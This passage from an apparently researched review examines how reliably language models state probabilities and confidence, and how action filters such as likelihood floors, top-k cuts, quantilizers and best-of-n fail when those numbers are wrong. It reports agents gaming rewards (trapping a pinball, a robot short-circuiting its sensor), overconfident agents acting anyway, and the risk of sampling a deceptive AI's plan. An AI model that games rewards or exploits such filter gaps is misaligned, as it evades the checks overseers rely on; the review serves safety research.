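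They used three contexts. The bare context was just the question followed by "Answer:". Another moved "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply. The original context was the full prompt that had produced the guess, with its instruction to give only a short guess and a probability. The averages over the 20 combinations were:

| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Written probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
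| Token score, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score, original context | 0.308 | 0.757 |

On average, the written probability ranked the answers better than the token score from the bare context but worse than the token score from the original context. Moving from the bare to the original context changed the AUROC gap between the two signals by 0.189 on average, more than the average size of the gap in the bare context (0.145). The better signal changed in eight of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the 95% intervals clearly favoured one signal in each context. In all 20, the token score ranked answers better in the original context than in the bare one.

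The context caused large shifts in calibration, but they went in opposite directions and cancelled out in the table. The ECE gap moved by 0.287 on average, compared with an average gap of 0.304 in the bare context, and the better-calibrated signal again changed in eight combinations. The average token score rose from 0.149 in the bare context to 0.732 in the original one. A score near 0.15 is about right for a model that answers 20% of the questions correctly, but far too low for one that answers 70% correctly. A score near 0.73 is about right for the second model but far too high for the first. So the original context gave better calibration in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those with accuracy below 50%. Which signal is better calibrated may therefore depend mostly on how hard the questions were.

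Kim and Kang also changed the prompt one part at a time to see which mattered. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised the token score's AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Also asking for a probability barely changed the ranking. The short-guess instruction probably helped because a model often answers a bare question with a full sentence, so without it the token score of a short answer partly measures how likely the model is to answer in that form.

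Kim and Kang recommend that a model score its own answer in the original context, meaning the prompt that produced the answer. This advice is harder to apply to a filter that checks actions from another source. In the original context, the guess the model had generated there scored 0.187 higher on average than its guess to the same question under a different prompt. In the bare context, the two guesses scored almost the same. A threshold set on a model's own actions could therefore be too strict for actions from elsewhere.

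Written confidence is also unreliable when a model rates an answer supplied by someone else, as it does when used to filter proposed actions by how likely they are to be right. In Kim and Kang's tests, a correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer received less confidence in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. Wording had a larger effect than correctness. On trivia questions, replacing an accepted alternative form of a correct answer with its standard form raised confidence by 0.114.

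The effect of context was at least as large in four bigger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. When models chose a lettered option, the effect was much smaller for most of them, and context never changed which signal ranked answers better. This is encouraging for agents that choose from a labelled list of actions. The experiments didn't cover closed models or models that reason before answering.

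### Language, difficulty and the form of the question

Written confidence can be as well calibrated as token probability in one language and worse in another. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on AfriMMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions translated from English into 16 African languages. In those languages, the expected calibration error averaged 0.561 for written confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English, the two were about equal. The models sometimes chose different answers under the two prompts, but the gap remained on questions where the answers were the same. The gap was small on a second test, which asked whether one sentence follows from another.

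Both signals ranked answers worse in the African languages than in English. The AUROC of token probability fell from 0.82 in English to 0.60, and that of written confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.54. Difficulty may be part of the reason, since the models were half as accurate in the African languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy was equal, the gap for token probability nearly disappeared, because token probability also ranked answers to hard English questions poorly.

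A model that declined the questions it was least sure of could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions if it had to keep its error rate at the English level. Recalibration cut the ECE of token probability to about 0.05 but left this share unchanged, because it didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence. A developer who tests a filter on easy English requests can't assume that it will work on harder requests or in other languages.

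Asking for a full distribution often helps, but not on every kind of question. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, had models list the possible answers with probabilities that sum to 1. For open-ended questions, the list included a "None of the above" entry for everything else. They compared this with asking for one answer and one confidence:

| Model and questions | ECE, one confidence | ECE, distribution | AUROC, one confidence | AUROC, distribution |
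|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.263 | 0.136 | 0.648 | 0.760 |
| GPT-4.1, open-ended | 0.277 | 0.100 | 0.679 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.425 | 0.202 | 0.658 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-4B, open-ended | 0.630 | 0.331 | 0.645 | 0.681 |
| Qwen3-4B, olympiad mathematics | 0.239 | 0.305 | 0.741 | 0.653 |

On the mathematics problems, the distribution prompt also lowered accuracy, from 73.4% to 67.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step solution leads to one result, leaving the model no plausible alternatives to consider. Removing the entry for everything else had the largest effect on the small model, Qwen3-4B, whose ECE on open-ended questions rose from 0.331 to 0.501. Probabilities that sum to 1 suit these questions, which have only one right answer, but not an agent's choice among several acceptable actions.

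### Confidence before and during agent tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked GPT, Claude and Llama models to estimate their chances of success before and during coding tasks. In the simplest experiment, each model predicted whether it could solve each of 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark before trying. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Newer Claude models did better than older ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

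In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from failure and act on their estimates. Each model received nine offers of work in a row, each for one coding task. If it accepted, it earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure, and it saw the result before the next offer. The tasks were chosen so that each model could solve half of them. With a chance of success p, the expected profit from accepting is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A stated probability of 0.75 therefore implies a profit of 50 cents per task, but a model that accepts every offer will break even. A model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per offer.

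GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions over the nine offers, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. Its written probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate, and its ranking of the tasks didn't improve. It earned more by declining more of the tasks it already rated less promising. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more, but every model remained overconfident.

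Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were consistent with maximising expected utility, with some risk aversion, if their written probabilities were taken at face value. The poor decisions came from estimates that were too high. Smolin and Wilder likewise found that stronger models mostly act in line with the probabilities they state, so an agent that overestimates its chances is likely to go ahead when it shouldn't.

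In the longest experiment, ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. The Sonnet models' ranking of tasks by chance of success improved over the early steps, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on those they failed. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better after finishing than at the first step. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others. The researchers had switched reasoning off in the two earlier experiments because a model could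 otherwise have solved a task before estimating its chance of success.

### Newer agents

Later models show the same overconfidence. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark. A second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success partway through each attempt and again after reviewing the finished code. This was not an exact replication of the earlier study, in which each model judged its own work as it went along. The average estimates were:

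| Model | Actual success | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the attempts, whereas it had risen for the Claude Sonnet models in the earlier study. The drop was about the same in successful and failed attempts. By the halfway point, Claude Opus 4.5's ECE had improved from 0.31 to 0.19, while its AUROC had dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Its estimates were closer to the true success rate but less useful to a developer deciding which attempts to stop.

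The estimates rose again when the reviewing agent saw finished code. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before any work began than after this review, but the differences were too small to be conclusive with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes the reviewer more confident and draws its attention away from how hard the task is.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence dropped by almost the same amount on good and bad code, so subtracting a constant from each estimate would have worked about as well. For the other two models, it dropped more on bad code, which would help filter out bad code, but these differences could be due to chance.

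King and colleagues tested still newer agents, which ran on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. Besides the bug fixes, they used office workflows, where 39% of attempts succeeded, and long tasks requiring specialised skills, where 49% did. GPT-5.6 Sol read each completed attempt and wrote its confidence that the agent had succeeded. Its ECE was 0.58 on the office tasks and 0.46 on the long tasks, and its AUROCs were 0.50 and 0.54. The much smaller Qwen-3.8 27B did better, with ECEs of 0.49 and 0.41 and AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.65, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a better judge.

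King and colleagues also scored the decisions that would follow from using these numbers to accept or reject each result, averaging over a range of penalties for accepting a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol's score was negative on all three sets of tasks, so rejecting everything would have been better. Splitting success into smaller claims, rating each one separately and multiplying the ratings made the numbers much better calibrated, but did not consistently improve how well they ranked the results.

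### Confidence in a single step

Most of these estimates concern whole tasks, but an action filter has to judge individual steps. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had an agent running Qwen2.5-7B write a confidence beside every action in a household game, a text adventure and a simulated online shop. Each number estimated the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. Labelling each action as right or wrong would have been difficult, because many different sequences of actions can complete such a task. The AUROCs were 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46, close to chance. Token entropy predicted success better in all three settings.

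Step-by-step results can also look better than they are. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, probably because long attempts usually fail. An agent could therefore score well by lowering its confidence at every step, without assessing its actions. Hathidara points out that confidence can also predict success because some tasks are easier than others. An evaluator can remove both effects by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step.

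After further training to predict outcomes, the agent's predictions identified, from its first step, which tasks it was likely to fail. They were much less reliable at distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The predictions are therefore useful for deciding whether to give the agent a task, but of little help in choosing which of its actions to block.

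## Filters that rely on how likely an action is

Some filters pass or block an action according to how often a reference policy takes it, without judging whether the action is right. The idea is that an agent that stays close to what trusted people do is unlikely to cause a disaster, even if it badly misjudges which actions are useful. Such a filter can keep only the most likely actions, or block any action whose probability is below a fixed value (a likelihood floor). A quantilizer instead ranks actions by estimated usefulness and samples from the top fraction q, measured by the reference policy's probability.

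An error in the probabilities affects these rules very differently. In the shared-drive example, the staff delete the whole folder once in a thousand requests, but the model writes 0.05. Suppose the agent scores each action by how much space it frees, which puts deleting the folder first and deleting duplicates second. Without a filter, the agent takes the top-scoring action and deletes the folder every time. With a cut or a floor, it takes the top-scoring action that gets through, while a quantilizer makes its own random choice. The chances that the agent deletes the folder are:

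| Rule | With the staff's real rates | With the model's written probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the three likeliest actions | 0% | 0% |
| Keep the likeliest actions until they reach 98% of the probability | 0% | 100% |
| Block anything below 0.01 | 0% | 100% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1% | 50% |

### Keeping the likeliest actions

A top-k cut keeps the k most probable actions from a list. Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) used one in *Keep CALM and Explore* to play text adventures, in which the player types commands such as "move rug". One of these games, Zork I, recognises 697 words, so there are about 200 billion possible four-word commands, only a tiny fraction of which do anything.

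Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 426 transcripts of people playing other games, so human play was the reference policy. At each step, the software searched for the commands with the highest token-level likelihoods and passed the top 30 to a second network, which had learned from the game's score which commands earn points. The average score over 28 games was 69% higher than the previous best system's.

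A top-k cut depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it is the rule least affected by errors in verbalised probabilities. In the shared-drive example, the fiftyfold error makes no difference because deleting the folder is still the least likely of the four actions. But a model that rounds to multiples of 0.05 produces ties, and if a tie falls at the cut, the choice of which action passes is arbitrary.

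The bigger weakness is that k is fixed. If the staff only ever archive (95%), ask the owner (4.9%) or delete the folder (0.1%), a top-three cut allows the deletion even when the probabilities are exactly right. A fixed k can also exclude good actions. The 15 most likely commands in Yao and colleagues' system included only about 30% of the commands that would have had an effect in the game. Both kinds of mistake were tolerable there, because a bad command in a text adventure forces a restart at worst. Yao and colleagues used the cut to make learning manageable, not to prevent harm.

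A top-mass cut lets the number of actions vary. *Self-imitation Learning for Action Generation in Text-based Games* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts with the same GPT-2 model and 30 candidates. It normalises the candidates' probabilities to sum to 1 and keeps the most likely commands up to a total of 0.6, with a minimum of ten. The list is short in familiar situations, where a few commands hold most of the probability, and longer in unfamiliar ones.

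They also trained the model further on its own best runs in each game. The average scores over six games, as a share of the maximum, were:

| Model | All 30 commands | Cut at 60% of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6% | 10.8% |
| After training on its own best runs | 24.8% | 31.4% |

The same cut helped the adapted model and hurt the original one. Most of the damage came from two of the six games, so the result is not very robust, but it makes sense. A top-mass cut discards everything outside the chosen share, so if the model has put its probability on the wrong commands, the cut discards the useful ones. The rule therefore needs accurate totals as well as the right order. On the shared drive, the staff's three most common actions cover 99.9% of their behaviour, but the model's probabilities for those actions add up to only 95%. A cut at 98% therefore also keeps the fourth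 action, deleting the folder.

### Likelihood floors

Unlike a top-k cut, a floor can block every action on the list, so the developer has to give the agent a fallback, such as asking the owner.

An error in a stated probability affects the filter only if it moves an action across the floor. With a floor of 0.01, it doesn't matter if the model writes 0.50 for archiving when the staff's rate is 0.60, but writing 0.05 for deleting the folder wrongly lets the deletion through. The filter therefore depends on small probabilities, which models write least reliably.

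With correct probabilities, a floor limits how much harm an action can do. Let p(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a, let c(a) be the action's cost, which is never negative, and let τ be the floor. The action contributes p(a) × c(a) to the reference policy's average cost, E_p[c], and the other actions can't contribute less than zero. So if p(a) is at least τ:

c(a) ≤ E_p[c] / p(a) ≤ E_p[c] / τ

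With a floor of 0.01, no action that passes can do more than 100 times the harm that the staff's behaviour does on average. If the written probabilities can be too high by a factor of R, an action that passes a floor of τ may have a true probability as low as τ/R, and the limit rises from 1/τ to R/τ times the average. The fiftyfold error on the shared drive therefore raises the limit to 5,000 times the average. The developer could restore the original limit by raising the floor from 0.01 to 0.50, but then only archiving would pass.

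A floor also relies on harmful actions being rare. Lin and colleagues argue that a model's unsafe actions tend to be unlikely, but still possible, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Yet their search for unsafe runs discards branches below a length-adjusted floor, and it still found unsafe runs. A filter with the same floor would have let those runs through. If the floor is based on the staff's rates, its effectiveness depends on how often the staff do harmful things, and it will also block useful actions that they rarely think of.

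### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015 and described them in the paper *Quantilizers*. She wanted an alternative to agents that maximise a score, since such an agent may raise the score in a harmful way that its designer never considered. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI system that is told to cure cancer and could lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal disease. People hardly ever do such things, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour would be unlikely to do them.

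A quantilizer needs a list of actions, the reference policy's probability and a usefulness score for each action, and a value for q. It sorts the actions from highest to lowest score and goes down the list, adding up their reference probabilities until the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total over q, it counts only the part of that action's probability needed to reach q. It then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their counted probabilities.

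In the shared-drive example with q = 0.1, deleting the folder ranks first, with a reference probability of 0.001, and deleting duplicates ranks second, with 0.099. These probabilities add up to 0.1, so the agent chooses only between these two actions. It deletes the folder with probability 0.001 / 0.1 = 1% and deletes duplicates with probability 99%. With q = 1, the agent would reproduce the staff's behaviour, and with a very small q it would almost always take the top-scoring action on the list.

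The guarantee follows from how the quantilizer divides up the probability. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. For an action that fits entirely within the top fraction, Q(a) = p(a)/q. For one that fits only partly, Q(a) is smaller, and for the rest it is zero. So for every action:

Q(a) ≤ p(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by a cost that is never negative and adding up over all the actions gives:

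E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) × c(a) = E_p[c] / q

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the reference policy. With q = 0.1 it is at most 10 times as high, and with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. The proof doesn't use the score, so the limit holds however wrong the score is. It also holds for every cost function, so the developer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful.

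Taylor also showed that no strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer. A strategy that took some action more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy would exceed the limit if that action were the only harmful one. Any strategy that respects the limit for every possible cost must therefore keep each action's probability at or below p(a)/q. A quantilizer gives actions as much probability as this bound allows, starting with the highest-scoring action, until the probabilities add up to 1.

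If deleting the folder loses the office 100 hours of work and the other actions lose none, the staff's behaviour loses an average of 0.1 hours per request. The quantilizer's loses 1 hour, which is exactly the limit. A floor of 0.01 does better here because it rules out the deletion. But a floor doesn't limit how often the agent takes an action that passes. If the staff took one harmful action 2% of the time and it had the highest score, an agent with the floor would take it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would take it 20% of the time.

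### Hidden benefits and approximate reference policies

The guarantee covers harms that the score leaves out, but it can fail if the score also leaves out benefits. Suppose that in 90% of requests the staff do something with an unscored benefit worth 1 hour, and in the other 10% they do something with an unscored harm equivalent to losing 9 hours. The staff's net unscored harm then averages zero. If the second kind of action scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it every time, causing 9 hours' worth of harm per request. MIRI's summary mentions this weakness, noting that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

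*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out how the guarantee changes with the size of the hidden benefits. If those benefits have no upper limit, a quantilizer has no guarantee, and imitating the reference policy is the only safe choice. The analysis also requires that the hidden cost of people's own behaviour is small on average. Carey defends this assumption in the post *When to use quantilization* (2019), arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves.

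Carey then tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with a misleading score. In a pinball game, for example, an agent could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. For each task, the quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 recordings of people playing. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the score exploited its flaws, and the quantilizers outperformed them.

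The comparison with plain imitation was less encouraging. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation at controlling a one-legged robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that the quantilizers learned from only a sample of human behaviour, and that the trained networks only approximated the intended distribution. So even a reference policy learned from thousands of real examples may be too rough for the theory to predict how well a quantilizer works.

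### The guarantee with written probabilities

Let s(a) be the probability that the model writes for action a. A quantilizer that uses these numbers keeps each action's probability at or below s(a)/q, so the guarantee now refers to the written distribution:

E_Q[c] ≤ E_s[c] / q

This limits the cost to 1/q times that of an imaginary office whose staff behave as the model wrote. Two further steps relate it to the real office. Let R be the largest ratio of written to true probability, s(a)/p(a), among actions that do any harm. Then s(a) is at most R × p(a) for each of those actions, and:

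E_Q[c] ≤ R × E_p[c] / q

For costs between 0 and some maximum C, there is another limit based on the total variation distance between the two distributions, written TV. The written distribution can have a higher average cost than the true one only because it gives some actions too much probability. The total excess is TV, and in the worst case all of it belongs to actions that cost C. So:

E_Q[c] ≤ (E_p[c] + C × TV) / q

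On the shared drive, the written probabilities are 0.05 for deleting the folder and 0.15 for deleting duplicates. The top tenth now consists of the folder's 0.05 and another 0.05 from the duplicates, so the agent deletes the folder half the time. Each deletion of the folder does 100 hours of harm, so the quantilizer's expected harm is 50 hours. This equals the ratio limit, which is 50 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 50 hours.

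The distance limit gives (0.1 + 100 × 0.10) / 0.1 = 101 hours, which is useless because the maximum in the example is already 100 hours. In general, this limit is informative only if TV is smaller than q. GPT-4o's written distributions had a mean distance of 0.22 from the Pew survey results. With errors of that size, q would have to be above 0.22 for the limit to be informative, even if the reference policy caused no harm.

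A small distance is sufficient for safety but not necessary. If the model had written 0.001 for deleting the folder and 0.199 for deleting duplicates, the distance would still be 0.10, but the quantilizer would delete the folder only 1% of the time, as it does with the real rates. A quantilizer needs accurate probabilities for harmful actions, though a number that is too low only makes it take the harmful action less often.

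Changing q can't repair the error on the shared drive:

| q | Folder deleted, real rates | Folder deleted, written probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 100% |

With q = 1, the agent ignores the score and so loses any advantage over imitation. Even then, it deletes the folder five times as often as a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and correct probabilities.

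The ratio R can be far higher than 50. If the staff delete the folder once in 100,000 requests and the model still writes 0.05, R is 5,000. If the staff never delete it, no finite R exists. Carey proved that a strategy can do unlimited harm if it gives any probability to an action that the reference policy never takes. Models that write distributions tend to give every listed option a probability above zero, so listing a dangerous action can remove the guarantee. A developer also can't calculate R without knowing the true rates of the rare harmful actions, and a developer who knew those rates would have little need for the written probabilities.

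These calculations use invented errors, and real errors could be smaller or larger. A search found no test of a quantilizer or a likelihood floor that used verbalised probabilities, though one may exist. *Quantilization*, an overview on LessWrong, where researchers have discussed the idea since 2015, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and none of the posts it lists has a title that suggests such a test. A useful test would need a task in which the experimenter knows how often the reference policy takes each harmful action, including the rare ones.

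### Missing and divided entries

Omitted mass does less damage to a quantilizer than to a floor, because a quantilizer can only pick listed actions. If the unlisted actions hold 20% of the true probability and the numbers are otherwise right, renormalising multiplies each number by 1.25. The limit for q = 0.1 then rises from 10 to 12.5 times the reference cost. The problem becomes serious when the listed actions hold very little of the true probability. If they hold only 2%, the factor is 50 and the limit is 500 times the reference cost. With an "other" entry, the numbers don't have to be renormalised, but the quantilizer may then select "other", and the developer has to decide what the agent does if that happens.

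Dividing one action into several entries can make a top-k cut fail. Suppose the model lists archiving separately for each of 20 years and splits its 0.50 equally, so that each entry gets 0.025. The three most likely entries are now asking the owner, deleting duplicates and deleting the folder, so deleting the folder passes the cut. With the staff's real rates, each archiving entry would have a probability of 0.03 and deleting the folder would still be last. The top-three cut was safe in the original example partly because of how the model happened to divide the actions into entries.

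Splitting an action's probability across several entries, such as separate phrasings, can also push every entry below a floor. This doesn't affect a quantilizer as long as the entries add up to the right total, but the numbers a model writes may not. For example, a model that writes 0.05 beside each of four wordings of the same deletion has given the deletion 0.20 in total. Even after renormalising, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would delete the folder every time.

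*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem in agents that learn from rewards. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper analyses an agent that finds all the high-reward situations and then settles in one at random. Under favourable assumptions, if at most 0.1% of situations have a false reward, this agent's average reward is at most about 0.06 below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1.

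The protection disappears if the agent chooses at random among high-scoring plans. There may be hundreds of plans for getting into the shower and only a few for doing the housework, so a random choice will usually end in the shower. Everitt and colleagues solved this by ensuring that the plans the agent chooses among get their rewards from different situations. For a list of actions, the equivalent is to merge entries that have the same effect before asking for their probabilities.

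### Errors over many steps

A limit that holds at each step may not hold for a whole task. Suppose the staff skip the backup in 1% of requests and, independently, delete a folder in 1%. Either mistake is harmless alone, but together they destroy the files, which happens once in 10,000 requests. If both mistakes score highly, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 at each step can raise the rate of each to 10%. The files are then lost once in 100 requests, 100 times as often as with the staff, although each step stays within its limit of a tenfold increase.

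Written probabilities that are too high add to this at every step. If the model doubles both probabilities, each mistake happens 20% of the time and the files are lost in 4% of requests, 400 times the staff's rate. Even a 10% overstatement at each of 50 steps multiplies the probability of a harmful sequence by up to 117.

MIRI's summary also lists repeated decisions as a weakness of quantilizers. One solution is to apply the quantilizer once, to complete plans, which would keep the chance of losing the files to at most ten times the staff's rate. But this requires a probability for each plan. There are far more plans than single actions, and most have tiny probabilities, so written numbers would be even less trustworthy. Applying the quantilizer to whole plans is unnecessary if the harm from each step doesn't depend on the other steps, because the total expected harm then stays within the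 same tenfold limit.

A floor can also fail over a long task, because the model may write a different number each time the filter queries it. Suppose the number for deleting the folder is below the floor in 95% of calls. If the agent proposes the deletion 20 times during a task, the chance that the filter allows it at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The developer can prevent this by storing the first decision and applying it for the rest of the task.

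### One model in both roles

A filter is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. Suppose an agent wrongly proposes to delete a folder in 5% of tasks, and a filter would wrongly approve the deletion in 5% of tasks. If the mistakes are independent, the agent deletes the folder in 0.25% of tasks. If both mistakes come from the same misunderstanding, it can delete the folder in as many as 5% of tasks, the same rate as without a filter.

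If one model writes both the actions and their probabilities, the same mistake can affect both. For example, a file on the drive might contain a false statement that the owner has approved deleting the folder. If the model relies on this statement, it will propose the deletion, and it may well write 0.40 if the developer asks how likely the staff would be to do the same. In the grid-navigation study, a single sentence asserting that a move was correct often changed the model's choice.

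Selecting the highest-scoring action makes the problem worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares choosing the best-scoring output to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Actions with inflated scores are likewise overrepresented at the top of an agent's ranking. A quantilizer can tolerate inflated scores if its probabilities are right. But if the same misunderstanding inflates both the scores and the probabilities, the probabilities will tend to be too high for the top-ranked actions.

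The developer can have a different model write the probabilities, in a separate call that leaves out the agent's reasoning and any text from untrusted files. This reduces the overlap between the agent's mistakes and errors in the probabilities, but probably doesn't eliminate it. Blandfort and Pawar found that the average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour better than its own forecasts did, so different models are likely to share some mistakes. Records of what the staff did are a more independent source of probabilities.

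### Sampling from the reference policy

All of these filters assume that the reference policy is safe. The quantilizer's guarantee is relative to that policy, so if the staff deleted the folder in one request out of twenty, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and perfectly accurate probabilities could delete it half the time.

Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argues that nobody knows how to write down a distribution that can be trusted over many draws. The natural substitute is a language model trained on human text and prompted for the plan of a good person who wants to accomplish the task, but the model may imitate someone who only believes they are good. As q gets smaller, the quantilizer relies on less likely outputs, which could include the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant human scientist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying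 model to the extent that it is more capable. A commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than agents that maximise a score, not necessarily safer than the model they sample from, but agreed that an unsafe reference policy is a bigger problem than the trade-off between safety and capability.

Better probabilities would not make an unsafe reference policy safe. But if the developer does trust the reference policy and can sample from it, a quantilizer doesn't need written probabilities at all. The simplest approximation, called best-of-n, draws n actions from the reference policy and takes the one with the highest score. The cost of the chosen action can't be more than the cost of all n draws added together, so for costs that are never negative:

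E[cost of the chosen action] ≤ n × E_p[c]

This is the quantilizer's guarantee with n in place of 1/q. On the shared drive, an agent that takes the best of ten draws from the staff's behaviour deletes the folder only if a deletion is among the ten, which happens 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and correct probabilities gives about the same figure. Sampling ten actions avoids having to estimate the staff's deletion rate of 0.001, which would take thousands of samples.

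Drawing more samples can make the result worse. With the flawed score, the chance of deleting the folder rises to about 10% for 100 draws and 63% for 1,000. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the true quality of the chosen output either moves in only one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. In the typical bad case, it rises at first and then falls. They developed a method for finding the turning point, but it needs examples whose true quality is known.

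Sampling also takes more computing power than asking for a list, since every decision needs n draws. Jermyn considers this a poor use of computing power compared with running a larger model. The draws must also come from a suitable reference policy. In the earlier example, the office agent archived the old files in 98 of 100 runs and asked the owner in the other two. If a developer used this agent as the reference policy, ten draws would all be "archive old files" about 82% of the time, leaving no other action to compare by score.

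## Other estimates and corrections

A developer who distrusts the probabilities a model writes can count its actions over repeated runs, have a second model score them, correct the written probabilities, or train the model to write better ones. Each method takes more work than a single request and suits only some meanings of an action's probability.

### Counting actions over repeated runs

An action's frequency across repeated samples estimates how often the model takes it. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) applies the same method to single tokens from closed models that return no log probabilities.

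As with token-level likelihoods, the developer first has to merge equivalent wordings, but merging texts that only look similar is risky. Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *SAGE*, note that general measures of similarity can treat the answers 52, 53 and 54 as nearly the same, although only one can be right. They compare numbers by value, multiple-choice answers by label, and free text by known aliases or meaning. For commands on a shared drive, a developer could run each one on a copy of the drive and compare which files changed. A copy is necessary anyway, because 300 test runs on the real drive might delete folders.

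Rare actions determine the cost. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing an action of probability p at least once is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

It takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an action at least once if its probability is 0.01 per run. An action with a probability of 0.001 has only a 26% chance of appearing in 300 runs. If the agent never deletes the folder in 300 runs, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%.

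Measuring an action's rate also takes many more runs than seeing the action once. If an agent deletes the folder in 5 of 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Estimating a 5% rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 runs for a single decision in a single situation.

Small samples can be enough for ranking. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test of whether a hidden model derives from a known one. The test estimates each token's probability from up to 16 samples, and the resulting order of tokens is nearly the same as under the true probabilities. But with 16 samples, the smallest estimate above zero is 1/16, or 0.0625, so a floor of 0.05 would block only actions that never appeared in the samples.

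### Scoring by a second model

When the agent runs on a closed model, a developer can give an open-weight model the same history and read the token-level likelihood of the proposed action. This takes one pass instead of repeated runs. The result is a true likelihood, but it describes the open-weight model's behaviour rather than the agent's. Suppose the agent deletes the folder in 5% of runs and the open-weight model gives the deletion a likelihood of 0.002. That figure is too low by a factor of 25 as an estimate of the agent's behaviour. If the developer trusts the open-weight model as the reference policy, however, 0.002 is the right number to use in the filter, and a floor of 0.01 will block the deletion.

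Most of the evidence that scores transfer between models is about whether answers are correct. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) reports that a second model's token probabilities were a better guide to which answers to trust than the first model's own stated confidence. This held for every model tested, and even a weak second model, Llama 2 13B, did as well or better. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write its confidence in GPT-4o's answers. Over five sets of questions, its average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, and its AUROC was 0.628, compared with 0.595. Scores likely transfer partly because many questions are hard for both models.

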